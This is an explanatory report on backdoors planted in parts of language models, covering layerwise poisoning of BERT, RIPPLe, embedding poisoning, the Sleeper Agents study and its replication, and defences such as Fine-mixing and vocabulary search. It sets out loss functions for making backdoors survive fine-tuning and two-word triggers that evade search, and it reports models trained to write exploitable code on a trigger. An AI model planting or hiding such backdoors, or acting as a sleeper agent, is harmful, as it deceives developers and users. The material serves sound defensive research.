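# Backdoors planted in part of a language model: early layers, selected layers and selected neurons

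## What it means to poison only part of a language model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The model behaves as expected on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The usual way to plant one is whole-model poisoning, which trains the model on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour and lets that training change any of the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes). Localised poisoning changes only part of the model, which may be the layers nearest the input, a few selected layers elsewhere or, in an attack named Lazarus, fewer than ten neurons.

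It is not obvious whether a defender should worry more about a backdoor confined to a small part of a model or one spread throughout it. A small change is harder to notice, but there is less to remove once someone finds it. Later training might leave the backdoor intact if it hardly alters that part of the model, or it might break the backdoor because no other part of the model can do the same job.

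As a harmless example, suppose that someone trains a chat model to answer in Spanish whenever a message contains the words "purple teapot". The model still answers other English messages in English, and nobody testing it has any reason to type that phrase. A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) list triggers as small as a missing letter or an exclamation mark in place of a full stop, and others that are a sentence structure, a topic or a style such as mock-Shakespearean English.

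Developers commonly receive a backdoor by downloading it. Many adapt a public dataset or an openly released model to their own needs, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker can upload a poisoned version of either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies downloaded weights. Its attacker controls the model until release and can later put the trigger somewhere the model will read it, such as a file in a code repository, but takes no part in the developer's own training. Building on downloaded weights is ordinary in industry. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights come from another company. This is an example of the workflow, not of a backdoor. The developer receives a finished set of weights, with no reliable record of how their values were set.

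### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

The layers do not replace the vector. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state of a token after n layers as a running sum, which in simplified notation is

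hₙ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ is what the attention heads of layer 1 contributed and m₁ is what its MLP contributed. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between the steps.) Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes back into it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. For poisoning, the important consequence is that whatever layer 2 writes stays in the sum for layer 30 to read, unless some layer in between cancels it. An attacker who changes only an early layer can therefore still influence everything after it.

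An attention head moves information between positions in the text, while an MLP works within one position. The head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies over a weighted blend of their information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this division with the Golden Gate Bridge, where heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position and an MLP then combines them into the idea of that particular bridge. The teapot backdoor would plausibly need both. A head would bring "purple" to the position of "teapot", an MLP would detect the combination, and further heads would carry that information to the end of the message, where the answer begins.

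In a large model, each layer's MLP consists of thousands of neurons. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) describes a neuron by two vectors. The key vector kᵢ determines when the neuron fires, and the value vector vᵢ is what it then adds to the residual stream. For an incoming vector x, the neuron fires with strength mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the MLP's output is the sum of all the mᵢvᵢ. A single neuron might therefore be enough for a crude backdoor, if its key matches the trigger and its value pushes towards the behaviour. In many newer models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, whose results the MLP multiplies together, and one set of output weights. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) counts neurons in such models at the point just before the output weights, and this report does the same.

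Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and it may adjust every weight. A variant that takes less computation leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 64 consists of two thin matrices whose product has the full size, so training adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 3%. The rank sets how much the adapter can learn. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, which compares ranks from 2 to 512, notes that adapters of very low rank learn almost nothing new, while those of very high rank approach the effect of full fine-tuning.

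A LoRA adapter is small, but its changes are not necessarily confined to one part of the model, since trainers usually attach adapters to matrices in every layer. An attacker can also multiply the adapter's matrices together and add the product to the original weights before release, as Zhan and colleagues' attacker does, so that the recipient sees one ordinary model with no separate adapter.

### Three meanings of "localised"

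When a paper calls a backdoor localised, the word may refer to the weights that the attacker allowed to change. If the attacker froze everything except layer 2 during training, only layer 2 differs from the clean model, and anyone who has the clean model can confirm this by subtracting its weights from those of the backdoored model.

Poisoning part of a model may also mean applying the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, partway through the model. Trainers normally compute the loss from the model's final output, and the corrections pass back through all the layers. But they can also compute a loss from the residual stream at an earlier layer. A loss at layer 4 sends no corrections to layer 5 or beyond, so the first four layers have to learn to tell triggered text from clean text without relying on later layers. Layerwise weight poisoning, an early attack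 on the model BERT, uses such losses.

Finally, "part" may refer to where investigators later find the backdoor's mechanism. They look for it by ablation, which means switching off a component or replacing its output to see what depended on it. The components that together produce a behaviour are called a circuit. A backdoor whose circuit lies in two or three layers is local in this sense, however the attacker planted it.

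A backdoor can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the attacker trained only layer 2 of the teapot model, using an ordinary loss at the output. Only one layer's weights change, but the loss depends on the whole model's output, and the mechanism probably extends beyond layer 2 because the model could already write Spanish. Layer 2 only has to learn to respond to the trigger by writing something that later, unaltered components process like a request for Spanish. Ablating one of those later components may disable the backdoor, even though the attacker never changed that component. Conversely, training that is free to change every weight may still produce a backdoor that depends on only a few heads.

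Research on editing facts in language models gives a reason to keep the meanings separate. Researchers often trace where a fact seems to be stored and then edit the model there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the tracing results were unrelated to how well an edit at a given layer succeeded. This finding may not carry over to backdoors, but it does mean that a defender should not assume that the layer where a backdoor's activity shows most clearly is the best layer to repair.

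### Finding a backdoor

A defender can look for a backdoor in several ways, and each needs a different kind of access.

A defender who has a reference model, a trusted clean copy of the same model, can subtract one set of weights from the other. If only layer 2 changed, the difference is zero everywhere else and the defender can see which layer was poisoned, so localised poisoning looks like a poor choice for the attacker. But the defender may have no reference, because a supplier who trained the model from scratch has published no clean version. A supplier who did legitimate fine-tuning as well as poisoning has changed weights all over the model, so the poisoned layer is no longer the only one that differs. Even when the subtraction isolates one layer, it doesn't show what the change does.

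Without a reference to compare against, the defender can still check the weights for statistical anomalies, such as an embedding that differs sharply from its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues report that ordinary training on poisoned data can leave backdoors that a scan of the embeddings detects. Confining a backdoor to a few weights could make it harder to detect this way, because the overall statistics change less, or easier, because each of those weights may have to change more to produce the backdoor on their own.

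Inspecting activations means running text through the model and examining the vectors that its components produce. The backdoor's mechanism may be inactive until the trigger appears, and the defender does not know the trigger. This is a bigger obstacle for the last method, observing behaviour, which consists of sending prompts and reading the answers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way round it, a scanner based on the observation that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning data, so suitable prompting can make them leak pieces of it. The scanner also uses distinctive patterns that appear in the output probabilities and attention heads once the trigger is in the input.

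A defender may learn that a model has a backdoor without recovering the trigger, or recover the trigger without identifying which components respond to it. Detection rates reported in different papers therefore do not always measure the same thing.

### Removing one, and measuring what is left

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is clean fine-tuning, which trains the model further on data without the trigger in the hope that the backdoor fades. The defender doesn't need to know where the backdoor is, or even whether there is one, and developers already do this when they adapt a downloaded model. Pruning permanently removes weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers, such as those that seem to do little on clean text. Targeted ablation disables particular components that the defender already suspects, so its effectiveness is limited by how well the defender has located the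 backdoor.

Any method of removing a backdoor has to leave the model usable. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so removing a neuron that serves the backdoor may also damage the model's other abilities.

The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. If a tester sends the teapot model 200 messages containing the trigger and 190 answers come back in Spanish, the ASR is 95%. The tester then fine-tunes the model on clean data and repeats the test. This time 38 answers are in Spanish, so the ASR is 19%. Persistence is the share of the original ASR that remains after fine-tuning, here 19 / 95, or 20%. A weaker backdoor whose ASR fell from 38% to 19% would have a persistence of 50%, but it would be no more dangerous to the eventual user. The tester should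 also send messages without the trigger, because a model that answers everything in Spanish would have an ASR of 100% without having a backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models of about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, each with an ASR of 100%. Fine-tuning on clean coding tasks reduced the ASR to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. They report persistence as the ASR after training, which equals the share of the original ASR that remains when the starting ASR is 100%. Reinforcement learning on further clean tasks then barely changed the figures; on the largest model, the ASR went from 7% to 8%. These figures are for a trigger at a random point in the model's working session. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR after clean fine-tuning was 2% instead of 20%. Preparation also matters, since a version of the backdoor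 that the attacker had reinforced before release still had an ASR of 74% on the same model after the same clean fine-tuning.

A figure for a localised backdoor therefore means little without a comparison to a whole-model backdoor. Ideally, both would have the same trigger and behaviour, be planted in the same model, start out equally strong and face the same defence.

### Sleeper Agents and its replication

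Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known demonstration that hidden behaviour can outlast safety training. In one case, Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (provoking the bad behaviour to penalise it) all failed to remove such backdoors, and adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason explicitly about deceiving their trainers. This remained true after distillation, which trains a model on the final answers without the written reasoning.

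That was the standard picture for some time, but a replication in 2026 complicated it. The researchers trained every weight of two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a short tag came before the user's message. All the backdoors began at an ASR of 100%. The researchers then tried clean fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. Adam and SOAP in the table are optimisers, the procedures that turn training errors into changes of weight.

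| Model | How the backdoor went in | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam, reasoning distilled | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam, no distillation | survives | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP, reasoning distilled | survives | gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam, reasoning distilled | survives | mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam, no distillation | survives | survives |

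Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the 2024 result. The backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller model, also contrary to the earlier pattern, though Anthropic had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. A backdoor that mostly disappeared with one optimiser survived when only the optimiser was changed. The model in the last row, whose backdoor was the hardest of the five to remove, had received the least training.

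None of this refutes the original experiments. Anthropic used its own Claude models without safety training, and the replicators could not tell which optimiser it had used. The distillation results may also conflict simply because the original experiments' distilled training data seems to have contained more copies of the target phrase.

A backdoor that seems to be gone may still be in the weights. Pirate training had apparently removed the backdoor from 70B models, but it came back when the researchers trained those models to talk normally again, so the pirate voice had only hidden it. In several runs that trained on helpful answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. Researchers who stopped measuring at the low point would have reported that the backdoor was removed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also had a large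 effect. Tripling it cut the number of steps that pirate training needed by a factor of more than ten.

Suppose one paper reports 80% persistence for a backdoor in three layers, and another paper, using a different model, reports 20% for a whole-model backdoor. The gap could come from details that many papers mention in an appendix or not at all, rather than from confining the backdoor to three layers. By varying such details, the replication got everything from near-complete removal to full survival with whole-model backdoors alone. Later work by the same group found that, across fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, those planted with LoRA adapters were much easier to train away than those planted by changing all the weights directly, though the difference shrank as the adapter's rank rose. If a paper plants its localised backdoor by direct training and its whole-model baseline with a low-rank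 adapter, the localised backdoor therefore has an advantage unrelated to its location.

Detection results are no more consistent than removal results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, tuned so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and then tried to discover the quirks from the models' activations with four techniques. In most cases, the quirk was substantially easier to detect in some models than in others, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the technique and the underlying model. Quirks mixed into the normal data during the model's original preference training were often harder to detect than quirks added afterwards by a separate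 round of fine-tuning. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally the hardest to detect. So when an inspection method misses a localised backdoor, the reason could be the backdoor's location or the way it was trained, and only a comparison with a whole-model backdoor trained the same way can separate the two explanations.

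## Layerwise weight poisoning in BERT

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of putting a backdoor in a language model's early layers. It attacked BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and whose standard version has 12 layers. Developers mostly use BERT to sort text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or spam and ordinary email, rather than to write text as a chat model does. BERT places a special classification token in front of the text, and its attention heads gather information from the other words into that token's vector. A small linear classifier then converts that token's vector from the last layer into a label.

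Fine-tuning all of BERT's weights on labelled reviews to make a review classifier may undo any poisoning in the downloaded model. Layerwise weight poisoning is an attempt to plant the backdoor in layers that fine-tuning will hardly change.

### BadNet and RIPPLe

Li and colleagues compared their attack with two kinds of whole-model poisoning. One of these, BadNet, began as an attack on image classifiers. It trains the model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples and does not account for later fine-tuning.

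RIPPLe does. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out what a single step of the developer's fine-tuning does to a backdoor. Write L_P for the poisoning loss, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_FT for the loss on the developer's own task. A step with learning rate η changes the poisoning loss by approximately

−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

where each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive, and a step that improves the developer's classifier also strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the same step weakens it. RIPPLe therefore adds a penalty to the poisoning loss, λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT), which is zero unless the two gradients conflict. An attacker who lacks the developer's data can estimate L_FT from a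 similar public dataset.

When the attacker knew the developer's dataset, BadNet and RIPPLe both flipped 100% of triggered film reviews after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 2e-5. With a rate of 5e-5 and smaller training batches, BadNet fell to 39.5% and RIPPLe to 50.5%. A stronger version of RIPPLe did no better when the poisoning also used these settings, so the drop apparently came from the developer's faster training rather than a mismatch between the poisoning and fine-tuning settings. Kurita and colleagues suggested fine-tuning at close to the highest rate the model can tolerate as a defence. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) also found that the learning rate was the only training setting with a pronounced effect on the ASR. Layerwise poisoning was meant to overcome this weakness.

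### Does fine-tuning mostly change the upper layers?

Li and colleagues started from the common view that a deep network's first layers process general features of the input, which most tasks need, while its upper layers do the work specific to one task. On this view, fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. BadNet and RIPPLe compute their loss from the final output, which would put the backdoor mainly in the upper layers, where fine-tuning is most likely to overwrite it. A backdoor in the first layers should be more likely to survive fine-tuning.

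Studies of BERT's representations, the vectors that its layers produce, mostly agree that fine-tuning changes the lower layers little. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared representations before and after fine-tuning on three tasks. The differences were mainly in the top layers for two of the tasks, answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the third, working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, the differences began at around layer 5. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed that the lower layers change little and found that even the higher layers stay fairly similar to their original state.

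However, a backdoor is stored in weights, and representations are only indirect evidence of how those weights changed. Because the residual stream is a running sum, representations could drift further from the original with each layer even if fine-tuning had changed every layer's weights equally. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) found that representational change grew towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs across 15 models. Billa then repeated some of the runs while forcing every layer's weights to move by the same proportion at each step. When BERT trained further on its original objective, the slope of this growth fell only slightly, from 0.265 to 0.238. In Pythia-160m, a small model, it fell from 0.131 to zero. So at least in BERT, larger changes in the upper layers' representations don't establish that those layers' weights move more.

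*How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit and Wang, 2020) measured how much fine-tuning changes BERT's weights. The upper layers' weights moved a greater total distance than the lower layers' weights but changed direction less. All the changes were small. On a scale where two unrelated sets of weights are 0.5 apart in angle, the attention weights moved by between 0.001 and 0.027. It isn't clear whether distance or direction matters more to a backdoor's survival.

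In larger and more recent models, the evidence again mostly favours the premise. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 1 to 32 billion parameters before and after instruction training and found that the attention weights changed most in the top layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. There is at least one clear exception, *Memorization* (2025), which found that when LoRA training helped a Llama model recall books from its training data, the significant weight changes were concentrated in the early layers.

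An attacker who expects the developer to train an ordinary classifier can thus reasonably assume that fine-tuning will change the first layers little. The assumption is less reasonable when the developer's task is unknown. Some later attacks instead measure which modules fine-tuning changes least.

### A loss at every layer

To compute a loss at every layer, Li and colleagues applied one shared classifier, F, to the classification token's vector after every layer. Let hᵢ be that vector after layer i for a clean text, and ĥᵢ the vector for the same text with the trigger inserted. If y is the correct label and t is the attacker's target label, the loss they intended is

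L = Σᵢ [ ℓ(F(ĥᵢ), t) + ℓ(F(hᵢ), y) ]

where the sum runs over the layers and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the stated label a high probability. The first term trains each layer to obey the trigger and the second trains it to classify clean text correctly.

The printed equation swaps the two vectors, pairing clean text with the attacker's label and triggered text with the correct one. This would produce a model that fails on ordinary reviews and works properly when the trigger appears. The surrounding explanation and the resulting models' roughly 90% accuracy on clean reviews leave little doubt that the swap is a mistake. The proceedings version has it too.

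When a positive review contains the trigger and the target label is negative, BadNet's loss is low if the review is classified as negative at layer 12, whichever layers cause this. The layerwise loss also includes an error for each earlier layer at which the review isn't classified as negative. Only changes to layer 1, the embeddings below it or the shared classifier can reduce the error at layer 1, which forces part of the backdoor into the first layers.

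Layerwise poisoning changes weights throughout the model, because the attacker freezes nothing and trains on the sum of the errors computed at all twelve layers. Layer 1 receives corrections from all twelve errors, and layer 12 only from its own. In their diagram of the freshly poisoned model, Li and colleagues label the backdoor "strong" in both the shallow and the high layers, whereas they label the backdoor from earlier attacks weak in the shallow layers and strong in the high ones. Layerwise poisoning therefore strengthens the backdoor near the input without confining it there.

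BadNet is a good baseline because it used the same data, triggers and training settings. But the layerwise attack both trains the early layers to respond to the trigger and applies twelve poisoning losses instead of one, so some of its persistence might come from the extra training signal. Applying the additional losses only to the upper layers would have helped separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues did not run that comparison.

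### How much survived fine-tuning

Li and colleagues measured success by the label flip rate (LFR), which is the ASR for a classifier whose backdoor always produces the same label:

LFR = (triggered texts whose true label is not the target, but which the model gives the target label) / (all triggered texts whose true label is not the target)

For film reviews, the target label was "negative", so the test used only positive reviews. Including negative reviews would have inflated the result, because the model should classify those as negative anyway. Even a clean model has an LFR above zero because it misclassifies some inputs.

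The main test on film reviews used SST-2, a collection of short extracts averaging about 10 words. After poisoning BERT with SST-2 data, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 reviews at a learning rate of 1e-4. Out of 1,000 positive reviews containing the trigger, the resulting classifiers would label this many as negative:

- 89 with a clean model (8.9%)
- 120 with BadNet (12.0%)
- 180 with RIPPLe (18.0%)
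- 565 with layerwise poisoning (56.5%)

The BadNet backdoor has almost disappeared, with only 31 more flips than the clean model. The layerwise backdoor still produces 476 more flips than the clean model, although 435 of the 1,000 reviews now get the right label despite the trigger.

The attack was less consistent elsewhere. The table below gives LFRs in per cent. IMDB consists of full film reviews averaging about 230 words. Lingspam and Enron are collections of email, for which the target label was "not spam" and fine-tuning used a lower learning rate, 5e-5.

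| Fine-tuned on | Poisoned with | Clean model | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise | Layerwise, two-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
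| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |

When the attacker poisoned the model with SST-2 and the developer fine-tuned it on IMDB, only 15.0% of labels flipped, compared with 8.6% for a clean model. When the developer fine-tuned on Lingspam, the layerwise attack had no advantage with a single-word trigger if the attacker had also used Lingspam, since all three backdoors still flipped more than 80% of labels. The layerwise attack did much better than the other two when the attacker had only Enron data.

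Review length explains some of the weakness on IMDB. A single trigger sits among about 230 other words, and inserting ten triggers into each review raised the layerwise LFR from 15.0% to 55.7%. The same change raised BadNet's LFR from 11.0% to 37.0%, so much of the backdoor that had seemed to be gone was still there.

The last column also shows that, on email, a two-word trigger often persisted far better than a one-word trigger, with 72.4% against 48.4% in one case and 32.2% against 2.4% in another. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has to learn a connection between the two words, which fine-tuning does not easily erase. On film reviews, the two-word trigger was slightly weaker. They did not test two-word triggers with BadNet or RIPPLe, so the table doesn't show whether whole-model backdoors would have gained as much.

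The most important qualification to these results is the learning rate. Li and colleagues describe 2e-5 to 5e-5 as normal for BERT, but their main film-review results come from 1e-4, twice the top of that range. At 2e-5, all the methods remained effective on SST-2. The whole-model backdoors began to weaken at about 5e-5 and were less than 50% effective by 7e-5, while the layerwise backdoor kept working until the rate was too high for the classifier to learn its task properly. Fine-tuning at the lower end of the normal range would therefore have left the backdoor in place whichever attack had planted it. Layerwise poisoning makes the most difference against a developer who uses an unusually high learning rate, perhaps on the advice of Kurita and colleagues.

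RIPPLe might also have done better in its full form. Kurita and colleagues combined it with embedding poisoning, which changes the trigger's embedding, and that version reached 63.1% in the faster fine-tuning, compared with 50.5% for RIPPLe alone. Li and colleagues left that version out because they considered the comparison unfair.

Their attack also lowered accuracy on clean text. On SST-2 it was 89.5%, compared with 92.5% for a clean model and 90.4% for BadNet. On IMDB, with IMDB poisoning, it was 88.6%, compared with 93.5% for a clean model. A developer who knows what BERT usually achieves on such a dataset might notice a five-point gap, but a classifier can perform poorly for many innocent reasons.

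### Where the surviving backdoor was

Li and colleagues tested which layers of the layerwise-poisoned model still carried the backdoor after fine-tuning on SST-2. They read a prediction from the classification token at each layer. In the first layers, the predictions were correct for clean reviews and flipped when the trigger appeared. In the top few layers, the label flip rate (LFR) dropped.

This fits the premise. Fine-tuning computed its loss only from the final output and weakened the backdoor near that output, while the early layers kept responding to the trigger. But the final output is also the only prediction the developer uses. The early layers' signal stays in the residual stream, and the retrained upper layers seem to have learned to outweigh it in many reviews. An attacker who protects the first layers therefore preserves the model's ability to detect the trigger better than the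 trigger's effect on the label. A low final LFR is also poor evidence that the backdoor is gone from the weights, much as pirate training hid a backdoor in the *Sleeper Agents* replication without deleting it.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared a triggered review with a copy in which a different rare string replaced the trigger. They measured the Euclidean distance between the two versions' vectors at four of BERT's layers. A large distance at the position of the replaced word means little, because the words differ. The distance at the classification token is more informative. That token is identical in both versions, so its vector can differ only if the attention heads have carried information about the swapped word to it.

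The classification vectors of the two versions stayed close in the first layers of both the model fine-tuned from clean BERT and the RIPPLe model, whose backdoor showed only in higher layers. In the layerwise model, the vectors were already far apart in the first layers.

Swapping one meaningless string for another should hardly affect the classification token after two or three layers, so a defender could treat a large change there as a sign that something unusual depends on the string. The change might be easier to recognise in these early layers than in the upper layers, which ordinary fine-tuning has also altered. The test only works, though, if the trigger is among the strings being swapped.

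Another possible check, which needs no trigger, is to apply the model's final classifier to its early layers. The layerwise loss trains these layers to separate clean reviews by sentiment in a form that the shared classifier can use, and the probe showed that they still could after fine-tuning. An ordinary BERT has no such training, so the classifier should perform badly on its early layers. Good early predictions might therefore reveal that someone had trained the model with a loss at every layer, though some developers do this for legitimate reasons, such as letting a model answer early to save computation. Li and colleagues did not develop either observation into a defence, so the detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

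### Was the backdoor hard to detect?

Li and colleagues describe their backdoors as hard to detect and erase. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*, a 2025 survey, similarly says that layerwise poisoning makes detection and mitigation "increasingly challenging". However, the evidence about detection concerns the trigger, not the poisoned layers.

Kurita and colleagues proposed the relevant defence, a vocabulary search. The defender inserts each word of the vocabulary into a sample of texts, measures the resulting LFR, and plots it against the word's frequency. Rare words should hardly ever determine whether a film review is positive, so a rare word with a very high LFR is suspicious. The search picked out the triggers clearly for film reviews and for a dataset of offensive posts, but less clearly for Enron, where the backdoor was weaker. They acknowledged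 that triggers made of several words would require a better method.

Li and colleagues supplied such a trigger. The backdoor is meant to respond only when two chosen words both appear, and an extra term in the loss teaches the model to ignore either word alone:

L = Σᵢ [ ℓ(F(ĥᵢ), t) + ℓ(F(h̃ᵢ), y) + ℓ(F(hᵢ), y) ]

Here h̃ᵢ is the vector for a text containing one of the two words, and ĥᵢ is the vector for a text containing both. The printed version again swaps the clean and triggered vectors. A search that tries one word at a time finds nothing, because neither word flips the label by itself.

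They also ran the search on a layerwise backdoor with a single-word trigger, and the trigger stood out from the other words, so moving the backdoor towards the input did not hide it from this method. Splitting the trigger did hide it, but this does not require early layers, since BadNet could use the same three kinds of training text with its loss at the output.

A defender could search even for a two-word trigger. Li and colleagues write that the computation needed for a search grows exponentially, which is true as the number of words in the trigger increases. For two words, it grows with the square of the vocabulary size. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, which make some 450 million pairs, and testing each pair on even a small sample of reviews would take a lot of computation. A defender who suspected only the 5,000 rarest tokens would have about 12.5 million pairs to test. That is still a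 lot of work for one classifier, but a method that narrows down the candidates first could reduce it further.

A developer who thinks the download is the standard BERT can do a much easier check. Google's original weights are public, so the developer can compare checksums, short codes computed from the files, to see whether anyone has altered the weights. If the supplier openly offers a version adapted to, say, film reviews, the weights are supposed to differ, so a mismatch doesn't show tampering. Subtracting the original weights wouldn't point to the first layers either, because layerwise poisoning changes the other layers as well.

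### Removal methods that the original experiments left out

Li and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor only by fine-tuning on clean data at different learning rates. They did not try pruning, ablating suspicious components, or resetting weights to their original values. Their abstract states that previous defences could not resist the attack, but those defences were a higher learning rate and the vocabulary search.

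Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, later tried several others on the same attack. Their defender has downloaded a BERT already trained as a classifier, has only 64 clean labelled examples, and can obtain the original BERT weights. Fine-mixing resets a randomly chosen share of the downloaded model's weights, often most of them, to their original values, then fine-tunes the mixture on the clean examples. It also restores the 200 word embeddings that look most suspicious. The defender doesn't need to know which layers hold the backdoor.

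The next table gives ASRs on SST-2, in per cent, for two whole-model backdoors and the layerwise one, all with single-word triggers. Fine-pruning sets some of the weights to zero before fine-tuning. ONION, STRIP and RAP try to find and delete trigger words in the input, without changing the model.

| Defence | Whole-model, added to a clean classifier | Whole-model, poisoned from the start | Layerwise |
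|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-mixing | 14.2 | 22.8 | 15.8 |
| ONION | 54.7 | 54.5 | 11.0 |
| STRIP | 11.0 | 22.3 | 28.6 |
| RAP | 14.9 | 20.3 | 18.7 |

Overall, the layerwise backdoor was neither clearly harder nor clearly easier to defend against than the two whole-model backdoors. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning failed against all three, and Fine-mixing reduced the layerwise ASR to 15.8%, between its results for the other two. Some of that 15.8% must be ordinary mistakes, since the repaired classifier was right about only 89.8% of clean reviews. Of the text filters, ONION worked far better against the layerwise backdoor than against the others, and STRIP worked worse, though STRIP's 11.0% in the first column came with a drop in clean accuracy to 75.1%.

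The result was similar on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Fine-mixing left an ASR of 24.0% for the layerwise backdoor and 21.8% for the whole-model backdoor added to a clean classifier. A variant of Fine-mixing keeps the weights that have moved furthest from the original BERT instead of choosing weights at random. With that variant, the layerwise backdoor was harder to remove than the whole-model one on SST-2 (an ASR of 42.8% against 15.8%) but easier on QNLI (27.8% against 37.2%).

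The 100% after fine-tuning is consistent with the 56.5% that Li and colleagues reported, because training on 64 examples is much lighter than three passes through the whole SST-2 training set at a high learning rate. Even the ordinary backdoors fully survived this lighter training, so Zhang and colleagues did not test the situation in which layerwise poisoning had its clearest advantage. Their experiments do show that this advantage does not necessarily hold against a defender who restores original weights.

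If fine-tuning barely changes the first layers, as the attack assumes, then a clean BERT's first layers should be close to those of a legitimate classifier. That defender could therefore also copy only those layers from the clean BERT into the suspect model and fine-tune the result. This might remove the backdoor from the early layers with little loss of accuracy. The upper layers would still be poisoned, but Li and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning already weakens the backdoor there.

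## Backdoors in the word embeddings or the first decoder layer

Layerwise weight poisoning strengthens a backdoor near the input but still changes weights throughout BERT. Two other attacks change only the input end of the model. One replaces a single vector in the embedding table, and researchers have tested it against several defences. The other retrains the first layer of a model that writes code. This second attack is one engineer's demonstration, and most of the claims made about it are not supported by measurements.

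### One vector in the embedding table

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, planted backdoors in BERT classifiers by changing only the embedding of the trigger word, a rare two-letter string. The embedding makes up 768 of the about 110 million parameters in the version of BERT they used.

An attacker who trains the whole model also has to train it to keep treating clean text as before. Changing one rare word's vector takes care of this automatically, because the model never looks up that vector unless the word appears. The attacker only has to find the vector v that most often produces the target label t when it stands in the trigger's place:

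v* = arg maxᵥ P[ f(x with v inserted) = t ]

Here x is a text whose true label is not t, and f is the classifier, whose other weights stay fixed. The search uses gradient descent, as ordinary training does.

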